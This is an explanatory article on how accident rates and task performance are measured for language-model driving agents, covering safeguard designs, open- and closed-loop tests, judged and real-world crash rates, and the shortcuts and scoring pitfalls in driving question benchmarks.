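# Accident rate and task performance in language-model driving: how each is measured and why they can diverge

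## Driving agents built on language models, and what a safeguard changes

A driving agent is a language model that answers questions about a road scene or chooses what a car does next. It usually takes images as well as text. Older self-driving software uses a chain of separate modules to detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers looked for alternatives because hand-written rules and interfaces break down in rare or complicated situations, and because mistakes in perception carry through into planning and control. Language models looked promising because they can follow instructions in ordinary language, reason about unfamiliar scenes and give reasons for their choices.

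Researchers grade driving agents on safety (how often their decisions lead to accidents) and task performance (how well they answer driving questions or complete routes). A safeguard is a component that checks the action an agent proposes and may change it to prevent an accident, without retraining the agent. Its effect on task performance is much less obvious, and depends on what the agent returns, how the test works and what the safeguard does when it finds a violation.

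### What a driving agent receives and returns

The main input is camera images, from a single front camera in some systems and six to eight cameras around the car in others. According to Hu and colleagues, some agents also use point clouds from lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and the car's own state, such as its speed and steering angle. The agent also receives text, which may be a route instruction, a question about the scene, or both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the language-model driver LMDrive for their experiments in *Causal Scene Narration*. LMDrive receives short template sentences such as "Turn left at intersection", with a separate notice to watch out for pedestrians.

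The agents' outputs vary more. Some agents answer in words, while others return a high-level action such as "decelerate", which ordinary control software then turns into braking. The agent in *EvoPlan* (2026) processes an image from the front camera about once a second and outputs one of four keywords: accelerate, coast, brake or emergency stop. An agent may also return a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach at set moments over the next few seconds, or it may set steering and speed directly. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models receive real camera images and control the steering and speed of a real car rather than a simulated one.

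For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, write the decision as

a = argmax π(a | O),

where O stands for the images and texts of the last few moments, π(a | O) is the probability that the agent gives to action a, and argmax picks the action with the highest probability. Not every design lets the language model have the last word. Hu and colleagues separate single-system designs, in which the model itself emits the action, from dual-system designs, in which the model supplies guidance and a separate planner works out the motion.

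A car is driving along a narrow street at 8 metres per second. An oncoming cyclist, riding at 5 metres per second, swings out around a parked van and into the car's path. If asked what the car should do, the agent might answer, "A cyclist is approaching, so the car should slow down." It might instead return the action "decelerate", or a trajectory whose positions get progressively closer together, which also means slowing down.

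When an agent produces more than one of these outputs, they can disagree, even though they look like versions of a single decision. The agent can write that it will slow down for a cyclist and then return evenly spaced positions, which describe a car holding its speed. Someone grading only the sentence will give it a good mark, while a program that compares the positions with the cyclist's path will find a collision. The agent can also mistake the bicycle for a motorcycle, give a muddled account of the street, and still brake in time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists "explanation-action mismatch" among the risks of language-based driving and describes the underlying difficulty as aligning reasoning in text with control in physical space.

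So a model can get a high answer score and still drive into the cyclist in the same scene. The answer score is a grade for the model's text, which comes from a grading model or from comparison with a reference answer.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses scenes recorded by cameras while a person drove. The agent sees the recording up to some moment and returns an answer, action or trajectory. Its output does not change what happens next, so a cyclist in the scene moves exactly as the real cyclist did.

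In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change the scenes that follow. These tests usually run in a simulator, commonly CARLA. If the agent brakes, the gap to the cyclist closes more slowly, and the next image shows that. If it brakes late, its delay leaves the cyclist two metres from the bumper, and it has to respond to that scene.

Guan and colleagues describe the strengths and limits of each kind of test. Open-loop tests are easy to run at scale and to reproduce, but they cannot measure whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes. They may also reward shortcuts, because an agent can match a recorded trajectory fairly well by extrapolating the car's present speed, with little use of the images. Closed-loop tests capture interaction and recovery, but they need more computation, vary from run to run and rely on simulated scenes that differ from real ones. Non-reactive simulation, as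 in the benchmark NAVSIM, falls between the two. It evaluates plans on real sensor recordings but does not capture full interaction with other traffic.

The distinction matters particularly for accidents. An agent's output can't cause a crash in a recording, so the tester has to infer whether one would have happened, either by checking whether the planned path overlaps the recorded positions of other road users or by asking a grading model. A closed-loop simulator detects collisions directly.

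Whether a test is closed-loop or open-loop also affects how it penalizes caution. If a safeguard stops the car for the cyclist, in a closed-loop test the car must later set off again, perhaps with traffic behind it and a time limit on the route. An open-loop test moves on to the next clip, so an unneeded stop is penalized only if the grader marks it as a wrong answer.

### Three ways a safeguard can act

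*SanDRA* (2025) gives the usual reasons for adding a safeguard to a language-model driver: such models have a limited grasp of physics, tend to hallucinate, and consider traffic rules only implicitly. Most of the earlier systems it reviews either did not verify the chosen action or checked it with hard-coded rules, another language model, or software that computes how critical a situation is.

A safeguard must first detect that an action is unsafe, and many do this with explicit rules. *SafeAuto* (2025) takes its rules from the California driver's handbook, such as stopping or decelerating at a stop sign, and weights them so that the system can handle uncertainty and exceptions. The safeguard of Zhang and colleagues has a rule for the scene above, which requires the car to stop or decelerate if a cyclist is approaching in front. Separate perception software finds the cyclist in the image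 and estimates the cyclist's position and direction of movement. These estimates set a statement, roughly "bicycle approaching, front centre", to true, which activates the rule.

Zhang and colleagues add a memory to this to catch dangers that the current image alone does not show. Their safeguard looks at which constraints were active over the preceding steps (four in the main experiments) and uses weighted rules about such sequences to infer which constraints should hold now. For each candidate set of constraints, it adds up the weights of the rules that the recent history satisfies, and a higher sum makes that set more probable.

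Suppose the agent proposes to hold its speed and the check finds a violation. Safeguards differ in what they do next.

A forced stop replaces whatever action the agent chose with stopping or slowing. Li and colleagues test a monitor that divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and triggers emergency braking when the result falls below two seconds. The car and the cyclist approach each other at 13 metres per second, so this monitor would brake once they are less than 26 metres apart. It would do so even if the agent was about to slow down or steer around the cyclist.

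A safeguard can instead replace the command with the nearest permitted one. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, describe the car's command as a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle minus brake, each between −1 and 1. Every rule sets a limit on one of the two. Together the limits mark out a permitted region C, and the safeguard executes

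x* = argmin ½‖x − x₀‖², over all x in C,

which means the permitted command x that lies closest to the agent's proposal x₀. A proposal that already lies in the region goes through untouched.

For an obstacle that is coming towards the car, their collision rule requires a gap of at least

v² / 2a + vδ,

where v is the closing speed, a the braking rate that the rule assumes and δ the delay before the brakes act. With illustrative values of 6.5 metres per second squared and 0.2 seconds, the cyclist scene needs 13 + 2.6 = 15.6 metres. The rule then turns the gap that remains into an upper limit on throttle. If the agent proposes 0.3 and the limit stands at −0.4, the car brakes at 0.4 and the steering stays as it was. The rule counts an obstacle only if it lies in a corridor around the agent's own planned path, so a cyclist who keeps to the far side of a bend does not trigger it, and the corridor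 narrows when the agent is already planning a way around.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested this on TransFuser v6, a driving network that is not a language model, but the method needs only a command and a description of the scene. A similar approach is possible for agents that choose actions from a list. One variant tested by Zhang and colleagues removes the forbidden actions and takes the one the agent scored highest among the rest, so "nearest" means nearest to the agent's preference. *EvoPlan* predicts the short-term consequences of each of its four keywords and rejects a choice if its predicted path breaks a rule. It then picks a substitute, giving the agent's own preference an adjustable weight.

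In action revision, the safeguard returns the decision to the agent, along with the constraint it broke, for a new choice. This is the main design of Zhang and colleagues. A second language model, GPT-4o, turns the active constraints into a short text, which the safeguard appends to the original input, and the same agent runs once more. For the cyclist, the added text might state that a bicycle is approaching and that only stopping or decelerating is allowed. The agent can then fit its new choice to the rest of the scene, for example by slowing rather than halting in the middle of the street. However, because the agent still makes the choice, a prompt cannot guarantee that it will obey the rule.

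These designs also differ in which score they can change. A safeguard that alters throttle and brake after the agent has written its answer leaves that answer unchanged, so it can prevent collisions without affecting the answer score. Action revision adds new information to the agent's input, so the text may get better or worse along with the action. A forced stop can also affect the answer score when the action is the text that the grader reads.

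Real systems often combine these replies. An early example, now of historical interest, is *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. GPT-4 chose which lane a car should drive in on a simulated one-way highway with three lanes, and gave its reasoning. It received no images, only a description of the surrounding traffic in words, produced from a template. A conventional controller then searched for accelerations and steering movements that would keep the car in the chosen lane at a safe distance from other cars.

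The controller also served as the verifier. If it found a solution, GPT-4 received a message approving the lane. If it found none, GPT-4 received a warning of potential collisions and had to choose again, a step called action revision. If the new choice also failed, the system kept the current lane and braked, hard if necessary, to hold its distance from the car in front. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this fallback does not account for the car behind.

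### What can happen to accidents and performance

Adding a safeguard to the same test may change the accident rate, task performance, or both. Accidents may fall while performance rises. For example, an agent may intend to hold its speed when doing so would hit a cyclist. If the safeguard slows the car, the cyclist gets past and the car completes a route that the collision would have ended.

A safeguard may also reduce both accidents and task performance, in the extreme case by keeping the car almost stationary. If it halts the car for every cyclist in view, including those on the far pavement, the car will hit very few cyclists. Most of those halts are unnecessary interventions, changes to actions that would have been safe, and each one loses time or turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

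If accidents fall and the performance score stays level, there are at least two possible explanations. The safeguard may raise the score on some routes and lower it by a similar amount on others, or the score may not measure what the safeguard changed.

A safeguard may also fail to reduce accidents. It depends on perception, which may miss a cyclist partly hidden behind a van. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a limit on steering can cut short a swerve that would have avoided the cyclist.

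Three views of the relation between safety and performance compete to explain which of these outcomes to expect.

One view is that a good safeguard both lowers the accident rate and improves task performance. A crash is also a failure of the task, so a correction that fits the scene should help with both, and a drop in performance suggests that the safeguard is crude.

A less hopeful view is that reducing accidents also reduces task performance. Rules need margins for error, and a safeguard that can only restrict the car will sometimes prevent progress the agent would have made safely.

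The remaining view is that answering questions well and driving well are largely separate abilities. An agent can describe a cyclist correctly and still fail to brake, so a change in the quality of its answers is weak evidence that it will have more or fewer accidents.

One of the two disputes that decide much of the argument is whether a grading model's verdict can substitute for observing whether a collision occurs. If a model that reads "decelerate" is usually right about what would have happened to the cyclist, then tests on text are evidence about safety. If it mostly gives higher scores to cautious wording, fewer judged accidents and better answers may be two measurements of the same change.

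The other dispute is over which score and which test scenes to use. A score that penalises a stalled route about as heavily as a collision can hide a safeguard's benefit, while a test made up of near-accidents gives a safeguard many chances to prevent accidents and few to disrupt ordinary driving.

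## How accidents are counted: judged, simulated and on the road

Published accident figures for driving agents range from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. Much of that spread has little to do with how well the agents drive, because researchers count different events and divide by different totals. They use four main measures.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accident rate | Cases in which a grading model decides that the agent's output would end in an accident | All test cases |
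| Open-loop collision rate | Planned trajectories that overlap a recorded road user or obstacle | All planned trajectories |
| Closed-loop collision rate | Simulated clips or routes with at least one collision | All clips or routes |
| Crash rate | Crashes on real roads above some threshold of severity | Distance driven |

### A grading model's verdict

The judged accident rate starts from videos in which something went wrong. *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025) contains 1,000 dashcam videos of real accidents between vehicles and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. It also includes a written description of each scene and 6,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on topics including the type of accident, its cause and how it could have been prevented. The 17 models tested did reasonably well on visible features of the scene but had far more trouble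 with accident types, causes and prevention, which are the questions closest to a driving decision.

A model can also answer many of the questions without the video. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on the questions and options alone, then again with 16 frames of video. Average accuracy was 46.91% without the video, about 22 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, and 62.61% with it, a further gain of about 16 points. Filtering out questions that models could answer confidently from text and for which the video helped little left 4,088 of the 6,000. On those, a model not used in the filtering gained 25 points from the video, compared with 13 on the full set.

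Zhang and colleagues measure accidents on the same benchmark. They define the accident rate as the fraction of cases that result in an accident given the agent's output, and GPT-4o and Qwen-3 each grade the cases. The main text does not include the grading prompt and refers readers to an appendix for details of the rate. It also does not specify whether the graders receive the video or only a description of it, or how they grade an answer that is sensible but vague.

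Whatever the prompt, the grader has to judge whether the recorded accident would still have happened if the car had followed the agent's advice. For the cyclist who swings out around a van, "decelerate" is not enough to decide this, because it does not specify how hard to brake. A car travelling at 8 metres per second stops within 5 metres if it brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared, but needs 32 metres at a gentle 1 metre per second squared. The grader has to assume a braking force, and that assumption determines whether the accident is judged to have been avoided.

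Judged by GPT-4o, DriveLM, one of three driving agents in the test, has an accident rate of 64.13% without any safeguard. Judged by Qwen-3, its rate is 81.28%, 17 percentage points higher. The two judges differ much less on the other agents, Dolphins (89.33% and 92.35%) and EM-VLM4AD (53.92% and 56.33%). Apart from the dispute over how far to trust such verdicts, the gap for DriveLM means that a judged accident rate needs to be reported with the name of the judge.

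Zhang and colleagues sort DriveLM's failures into four types, totaling 6,413. That is 64.13% of 10,000, a denominator that fits 1,000 videos with ten repetitions of the experiment. The rate has a standard deviation of only 0.13 across the repetitions, so repeating the test changes it very little. A fresh sample of 1,000 accident videos would probably change it more, because ordinary sampling error for a rate of 64% is about 3 percentage points either way.

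Some judged accidents may also come from answers that could not be turned into a clear action, rather than from decisions to drive into someone. The largest failure type, with 2,400 of the 6,413 cases, is a catch-all category whose examples include ambiguous instructions and mismatches in parsing the agent's action.

The main limitation is that every video contains an accident, so an agent that always answers "stop" has few chances to be wrong. Including videos without accidents would expose such an agent. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026) contains more than 600 dashcam clips of collisions, near-misses and drives without incident, but it is designed to grade structured answers about the scene, not to estimate accidents.

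In a small laboratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grading model with a fixed rule. An experienced driver drove in a vehicle simulator while a pedestrian rushed into the lane, and the researchers later fed the recorded views to DriveLM. They counted a collision if neither the agent nor its safeguard called for a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the annotated moment of impact. In 20 trials per condition, DriveLM had 13 collisions alone and 8 with the safeguard, while the human driver had 7.

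Anyone can check such a rule, unlike a hidden prompt, but it is crude. A stop command half a second before impact counts as safe, even though a car moving at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time and needs almost 5 metres to stop. A swerve that would have missed the pedestrian counts as a collision. The human driver's collisions come from the simulator's log, so the comparison with a person uses two different measures.

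### Overlap with a recording

When an agent returns a trajectory, the tester can replace the grading model with a geometric check. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the open-loop collision rate in *Senna-2* as the proportion of predicted trajectories that collide with other traffic or static obstacles. In their system, a language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as "decelerate" or "turn left", and a separate planner converts it into a trajectory. On a 100-hour subset of recorded human driving, 0.288% of the trajectories collided, nearly all with moving objects.

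The result depends on how far ahead the program looks. Suppose the cyclist is 30 metres away and the gap is closing at 13 metres per second. If the plan holds the car's speed, the car reaches the cyclist after 2.3 seconds, so a three-second check detects a collision that a two-second check misses.

*VLGA* (Yao, Kurra and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates at one, two and three seconds on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving with 6,019 validation samples. The larger version of its language-model driver, running without measured data on the car's own motion, has rates of 0.02%, 0.06% and 0.18% under one common scoring protocol. The three-second rate is 0.50% under another. These rates represent few collisions, since a tenth of a percentage point of 6,019 samples is about six plans.

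An agent can have a low collision rate without understanding the scene. If it only extrapolates the car's present speed, its plan can still match the recorded path fairly well. The human driver did not crash, so a plan close to the human's path will usually avoid collisions too. The same extrapolation would hit the cyclist, but such moments are rare in ordinary recordings and barely affect the average rate.

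Yao and colleagues call this ego-state leakage. They discuss only its effect on the distance between the planned and the human path, but their results also show how collisions change. The table gives averages over the three horizons under the first protocol, for models with and without measured data on the car's own motion. OmniDrive and VLGA-Large contain language models, while BEV-Planner and VAD do not.

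| Model | Distance from human path, with motion data | Without | Collision rate, with motion data | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 0.33 m | 0.84 m | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| BEV-Planner | 0.35 m | 0.55 m | 0.34% | 0.59% |
| VLGA-Large | 0.41 m | 0.50 m | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.72 m | 0.33% | 0.21% |

All four models stay closer to the human path when they have the motion data, but the effect on collisions varies. Without the data, OmniDrive's collision rate triples, rising by 0.64 percentage points, while VLGA-Large's hardly changes. VAD's plans lie almost twice as far from the human path without the data, yet they collide less often. Leakage can therefore make an open-loop collision rate look better, but no fixed correction works for every model, and collisions still need to be checked when the distance error is small.

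Even without leakage, the measure covers only a few seconds at a time, and other road users cannot react to the agent's plan.

### Collisions in simulation

For their closed-loop test, Song and colleagues selected 1,300 high-risk clips of 15 to 40 seconds from recorded drives in dense traffic. They turned each clip into a three-dimensional environment with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images so that a computer can render it from new positions. They used 1,044 clips for training and the other 256 for the test.

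They then report several safety measures from the same runs:

- The collision rate is the share of clips in which any collision occurs. For Senna-2 it is 26.9%, or about 69 of the 256 clips.
- The at-fault collision rate is the share of clips in which a collision occurs because of the car's own inappropriate decisions. It is 7.7%, or about 20 clips.
- Safety@1 and Safety@2 are the shares of clips in which the time to collision never falls to one second or two seconds. They are 66.7% and 56.5%.

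Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, and it triggers the emergency-braking monitor of Li and colleagues. It picks up near-misses that a collision rate ignores, such as when a driver brakes late but successfully. About 73% of Senna-2's clips had no collision, but only 66.7% kept the time to collision above one second, so in roughly 6% of clips the car came within a second of hitting something but avoided it. A short time to collision may still be harmless if the other vehicle is already turning away.

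The at-fault rate counts only collisions caused by the agent's inappropriate decisions, because someone else can run into the car and the agent may have had no way to prevent it. Simulation can make such cases more common. If the surrounding cars replay their recorded motion, one of them may hit the back of an agent that slowed earlier than the human did, where a real driver would have braked. Excluding these collisions is reasonable, but the numerator then depends on judgement again, because someone has to decide which decisions were inappropriate. It can also hide a real danger of sudden braking.

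The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Song and colleagues compare Senna-2 with its predecessor Senna and with RAD, a driving policy trained by trial and error in similar reconstructed scenes. RAD has fewer collisions than Senna (28.1% of clips against 31.0%), but Senna has a very slightly lower at-fault rate and stays more than a second away from a collision more often (63.8% against 61.3%). Senna-2's headline improvement over Senna is a 30.6% relative reduction in at-fault collisions, which is 3.4 percentage points, or about nine clips in 256.

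The results also show that open-loop and closed-loop collision rates can be only loosely related. ResAD and TransFuser are two driving networks without a language model. ResAD collides much less than TransFuser on recorded drives (0.378% against 0.981%) but more in the reconstructed clips (50.9% against 43.5%). Senna-2's two rates also diverged during training. After the first of three stages, its open-loop rate was 0.281% and its at-fault rate was 14.4%. After all three, the at-fault rate had almost halved to 7.7%, but the open-loop rate had risen slightly to 0.288%, so anyone looking only at the open-loop rate would have missed the safety improvement.

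Part of this gain may be specific to the test, which is close to what the last training stage optimized. That stage used clips from the same collection and penalized plans whenever the time to collision fell below three seconds.

Senna-2's collision rates of 0.288% and 26.9% measure different things. The first is a share of short plans from recorded driving, and the second is a share of much longer simulated clips that the researchers picked for their danger. Because the car has more time to hit something in a longer clip and more to hit in a high-risk one, the gap doesn't show that Senna-2 drives almost a hundred times worse in simulation.

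In CARLA, testers more often report the share of routes with a collision or list every infraction, meaning every breach of the test's driving rules. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, found that collisions make up most infractions in closed-loop runs, and that many timeouts and blocked cars result directly from an earlier collision. A list of infractions can therefore count one crash twice, first as a collision and again as the timeout or blockage it caused. The share of routes with a collision counts that crash once, but it also counts a route with three collisions the same as a route with one.

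All of these rates combine scraped kerbs with injuries to people unless the tester reports them separately. Koran and colleagues collected 1,521 collision clips from CARLA, of which 1,331 involved vehicles, 135 involved the fixed surroundings and 55 involved pedestrians. An overall collision rate from that mixture is weak evidence about the risk to vulnerable road users, such as those in *VRU-Accident*.

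### Crashes per million miles

On real roads, the natural denominator for a crash rate is distance driven. In *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated a crash rate for Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study concerns automated vehicles in general and does not discuss language models, so it is not evidence about the safety of language-model driving agents, but it does show how much work it takes to calculate a crash rate.

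Crash counts, the numerator of the crash rate, are hard to compare between automated cars and human drivers. During the study period, July 2021 to December 2024, US companies had to report even trivial contacts involving an automated car, while people often do not report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records, which left 977 incidents. They dropped events that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control, and two that lacked a usable description. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

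Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million driverless miles in that time and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate is lower by 2.78 crashes per million miles, or 68%.

With only 64 crashes, chance could noticeably shift the measured rate. If crashes occur independently, the count has a standard deviation of √64 = 8, and a 95% range extends about two standard deviations, or 16 crashes (25%), in each direction. The underlying rate could therefore plausibly lie between 0.97 and 1.60. The human count is around 900,000 and adds almost no uncertainty. Teoh and colleagues give the ratio of the two rates as 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

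Chance is a much bigger problem for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The data are therefore consistent with Waymo being much safer around cyclists or much more dangerous. Its cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have only about one in 50 million miles, so this is also weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

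The threshold for counting an incident as a crash affects the accident rate even more than chance does. The cleaned data contain 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues classified as a definite "yes" gives 0.5. They included the "maybe" cases to be conservative, but the result still depends on how they interpreted short and partly redacted descriptions. To check their classification, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. This supports the order of the categories, but not the exact cutoff they chose.

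The rate includes crashes regardless of blame, as Senna-2's overall collision rate does. The Waymo car was standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes and struck the other party in 11. Teoh and colleagues considered it the main contributor in 5 crashes and rated another 5 as "maybe".

Waymo's crash rate and the human rate are only partly comparable. Both exclude freeways, where Waymo did not run driverless cars at the time. But almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so Waymo's cars may have driven more on slower streets. The mix of cities makes little difference. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the human figure from 4.06 to about 3.84, and Waymo's is still 67% lower.

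No maker of a language-model driver appears to have a comparable figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Without the mileage, outsiders can count those companies' reported crashes but cannot calculate crash rates.

### Why 64% and 1.28 do not compare

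It is tempting to set DriveLM's judged accident rate of 64% beside Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles and conclude that one is vastly more dangerous. The numbers have different units, and the missing link between them is how often dangerous situations arise. Roughly,

crashes per million miles = N × p,

where N is the number of dangerous situations a car meets per million miles and p is the share of them that end in a crash. A judged accident rate is at best an estimate of p for one kind of situation. If a car met two such situations per million miles, a p of 0.64 would give 1.28 crashes, exactly Waymo's figure. If it met two hundred, the result would be 128. A benchmark made up entirely of accidents contains no ordinary miles from which to estimate N.

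Even p is misleading, because the set contains only videos that ended in an accident. The recorded traffic therefore has an accident rate of 100%, and by this measure DriveLM's 64% would look like an improvement on human driving.

N also depends on the driver. A driver who slows down before the parked van may never have to make an emergency decision about the cyclist behind it. A test that starts when the cyclist is already in the car's path doesn't measure whether the driver would have slowed down earlier.

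## How task performance is scored: answers and completed routes

Papers on driving agents use the phrase "task performance" for two different things. Zhang and colleagues use it for the grades that language models give to an agent's answers. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measure how far a simulated car gets along its routes and how many of them it finishes. In *LLM4AD*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing studies and found both driving metrics and language-quality metrics, but no unified benchmark. When a paper reports that a safeguard preserves task performance, this may mean that the agent's answers are as good as before or that the car still finishes its routes, and neither result implies the other.

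### Questions about a scene

The DriveLM benchmark, which shares its name with a driving agent, is commonly used to score models' answers. Its questions cover perception (what is in the scene), prediction (what other road users will do) and planning (what the car should do). *VeriDrive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) reports that the benchmark organizes these questions into graphs and refers to particular objects in the scene.

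For the cyclist who swings out around a parked van, a chain of this kind might run as follows:

- Perception: "What is ahead of the car?" A cyclist, coming round a parked van.
- Prediction: "Where will the cyclist go?" Into the car's path.
- Planning: "What should the car do?" Slow down and yield.

The chain helps a tester find where an answer went wrong. An agent that misses the cyclist in the first question has little basis for answering the third. However, if all three questions count equally, an agent could describe the scene correctly in the first two, wrongly tell the car to hold its speed in the third, and still score 67%.

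Testers grade answers in three main ways. In a multiple-choice test, the agent gets a mark if the option it picks matches the answer key. Word-overlap scoring counts the words or short sequences of words that a free-text reply shares with a reference answer. In the third method, another language model grades the reply.

Suppose the reference answer to the planning question is "Slow down and yield to the cyclist, then proceed." Three possible short replies are "Stop", "Slow and yield, then proceed" and "Continue". A fourth gives the same bad advice as "Continue", but more fluently: "A cyclist is coming round the parked van into the car's path. Continue, and the cyclist will slow down and yield to the car."

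The table shows hand-graded scores for all four replies. Word overlap is how many of the reference's nine words appear in the reply. The rubric, made up for this example, gives 25 points each for naming the other road user, predicting its movement, choosing a safe action and explaining what to do afterwards.

| Reply | Multiple choice | Word overlap | Rubric | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
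| "Stop" | Wrong | 0 of 9 | 25 | No collision, if the car brakes hard |
| "Slow and yield, then proceed" | Right | 5 of 9 | 50 | No collision, if the car slows enough |
| "Continue" | Wrong | 0 of 9 | 0 | Collision |
| Fluent version of "Continue" | Wrong | 7 of 9 | 50 | Collision |

Multiple choice and word overlap give "Stop" and "Continue" the same score, although stopping probably avoids the cyclist and continuing hits him. The fluent reply has the highest word overlap because it contains almost all the right words, but in it the cyclist yields instead of the car. Counting longer word sequences would not fix this, since the reply contains "slow down and yield to the" in the same order as the reference.

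The rubric at least scores "Stop" and "Continue" differently. It gives "Stop" only half the points of the fuller reply, which is partly justified because a car that stops and never sets off again blocks the street. But it also gives the fluent reply as many points as the correct one, because the points for describing the danger make up for those lost by a plan that ignores it.

A grader could avoid this by giving zero to any unsafe plan. But deciding which plans are unsafe is the same judgement that produces the judged accident rate. The answer score and the accident rate would then partly measure the same thing, so an improvement in both would be weaker evidence than it appears.

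Zhang and colleagues use two models to grade an agent's responses. GPT-4o gives the GPT Score and Qwen-3 gives the Qwen Score, with higher being better for both. The main text gives no rubric or scale, so it is unclear how much of a score depends on the safety of the plan and how much on completeness or wording. The two scores can also rank agents differently. On *VRU-Accident*, without safeguards, Dolphins has a higher GPT Score than DriveLM but a lower Qwen Score.

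On the DriveLM benchmark, also without safeguards, the agent EM-VLM4AD has the highest GPT Score, 66.40, compared with 58.39 for the DriveLM agent and 44.95 for Dolphins. According to the overview by Cui and colleagues, EM-VLM4AD outputs only text, while DriveLM also outputs a trajectory and Dolphins an action. The system with the best "task performance" score would therefore need another component to turn its answers into driving. Zhang and colleagues interpret a drop in answer scores as harm to "driving task completion", although no car drives a route in that test.

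### Answering without the video

As the results on *VRU-Accident* showed, a high answer score may not even mean that the model used the images. Korkut and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without 16 frames of video on three other public benchmarks of multiple-choice accident questions. For all four, they calculated two quantities:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy from guessing

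Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

Accuracy with video is therefore the sum of the guessing rate, the Blind Gap and the Visual Gain. The table shows this breakdown, averaged over four models. The first and last columns are percentages, and the middle two are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Blind Gap | Visual Gain | Accuracy with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
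| MM-AU | 20.00 | 33.25 | −4.62 | 48.64 |
| *VRU-Accident* | 25.00 | 21.91 | 15.70 | 62.61 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.00 | 5.89 | 11.83 | 42.71 |
| AccidentBench | 25.24 | 4.73 | 3.09 | 33.05 |

The breakdown suggests that models understand the videos in MM-AU less well than those in SUTD-TrafficQA, even though their accuracy on MM-AU is higher. On MM-AU, the models did better without the video. Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model that cannot process images, scored 51.45%, higher than any of the four vision-language models with video, though it is also larger than those four. Giving one of the vision-language models more than 16 frames, up to 256, lowered its accuracy further, so the problem was not simply too few frames.

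MM-AU is unusually easy to exploit because every question asks for the cause of the accident, and the wrong options come from other categories of accident. One phrase is the correct answer 234 times, so a model can do well by learning which phrases are common. *VRU-Accident* has more varied answers, including 712 different ways of preventing an accident, and GPT-4o wrote its wrong options to be plausible for each video. Even so, its Blind Gap is the second largest of the four.

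To find the questions responsible, Korkut and colleagues gave each one a Shortcut Score,

S = T − V.

T measures how well language models answer a question without the video. A model scores zero if it is wrong and up to one, depending on its confidence, if it is right, and T is the average of these scores. V is the average amount by which the video raises the probability that vision-language models assign to the correct answer, divided by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of options. Only questions with S of at most 0.1 were kept.

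Suppose a four-option question has a T of 0.6, and the video raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.85. Then V is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2 and S is 0.4, so the filter removes the question. If T is 0.2 and the video raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.85, V is 0.8 and S is −0.6, so the filter keeps it.

Korkut and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that removes every question a model answers correctly without the video, but this removed questions for which the video was useful. On the remaining *VRU-Accident* questions, the model held out of the filtering scored 10.65 percentage points lower with the video than without it. After filtering by Shortcut Score, the same model scored 25 points higher with the video.

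Filtering questions by Shortcut Score does not remove all the shortcuts. On *VRU-Accident*, it reduced that model's Blind Gap by about a quarter, from 25.10 to 18.76 points, although the paper describes the gap as roughly halved. On MM-AU, it reduced the Blind Gap from 25.70 to 10.38 points but kept only 836 of 2,453 questions.

Training on accident questions can raise accuracy with or without improving a model's use of the video, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't establish that the model understands accidents better. After such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the full *VRU-Accident* set rose by 6.25 percentage points, of which 5.37 came from a larger Visual Gain. On the filtered MM-AU questions, its accuracy rose by 1.56 points, but the Visual Gain fell by 3.11 points while the Blind Gap grew by 4.67.

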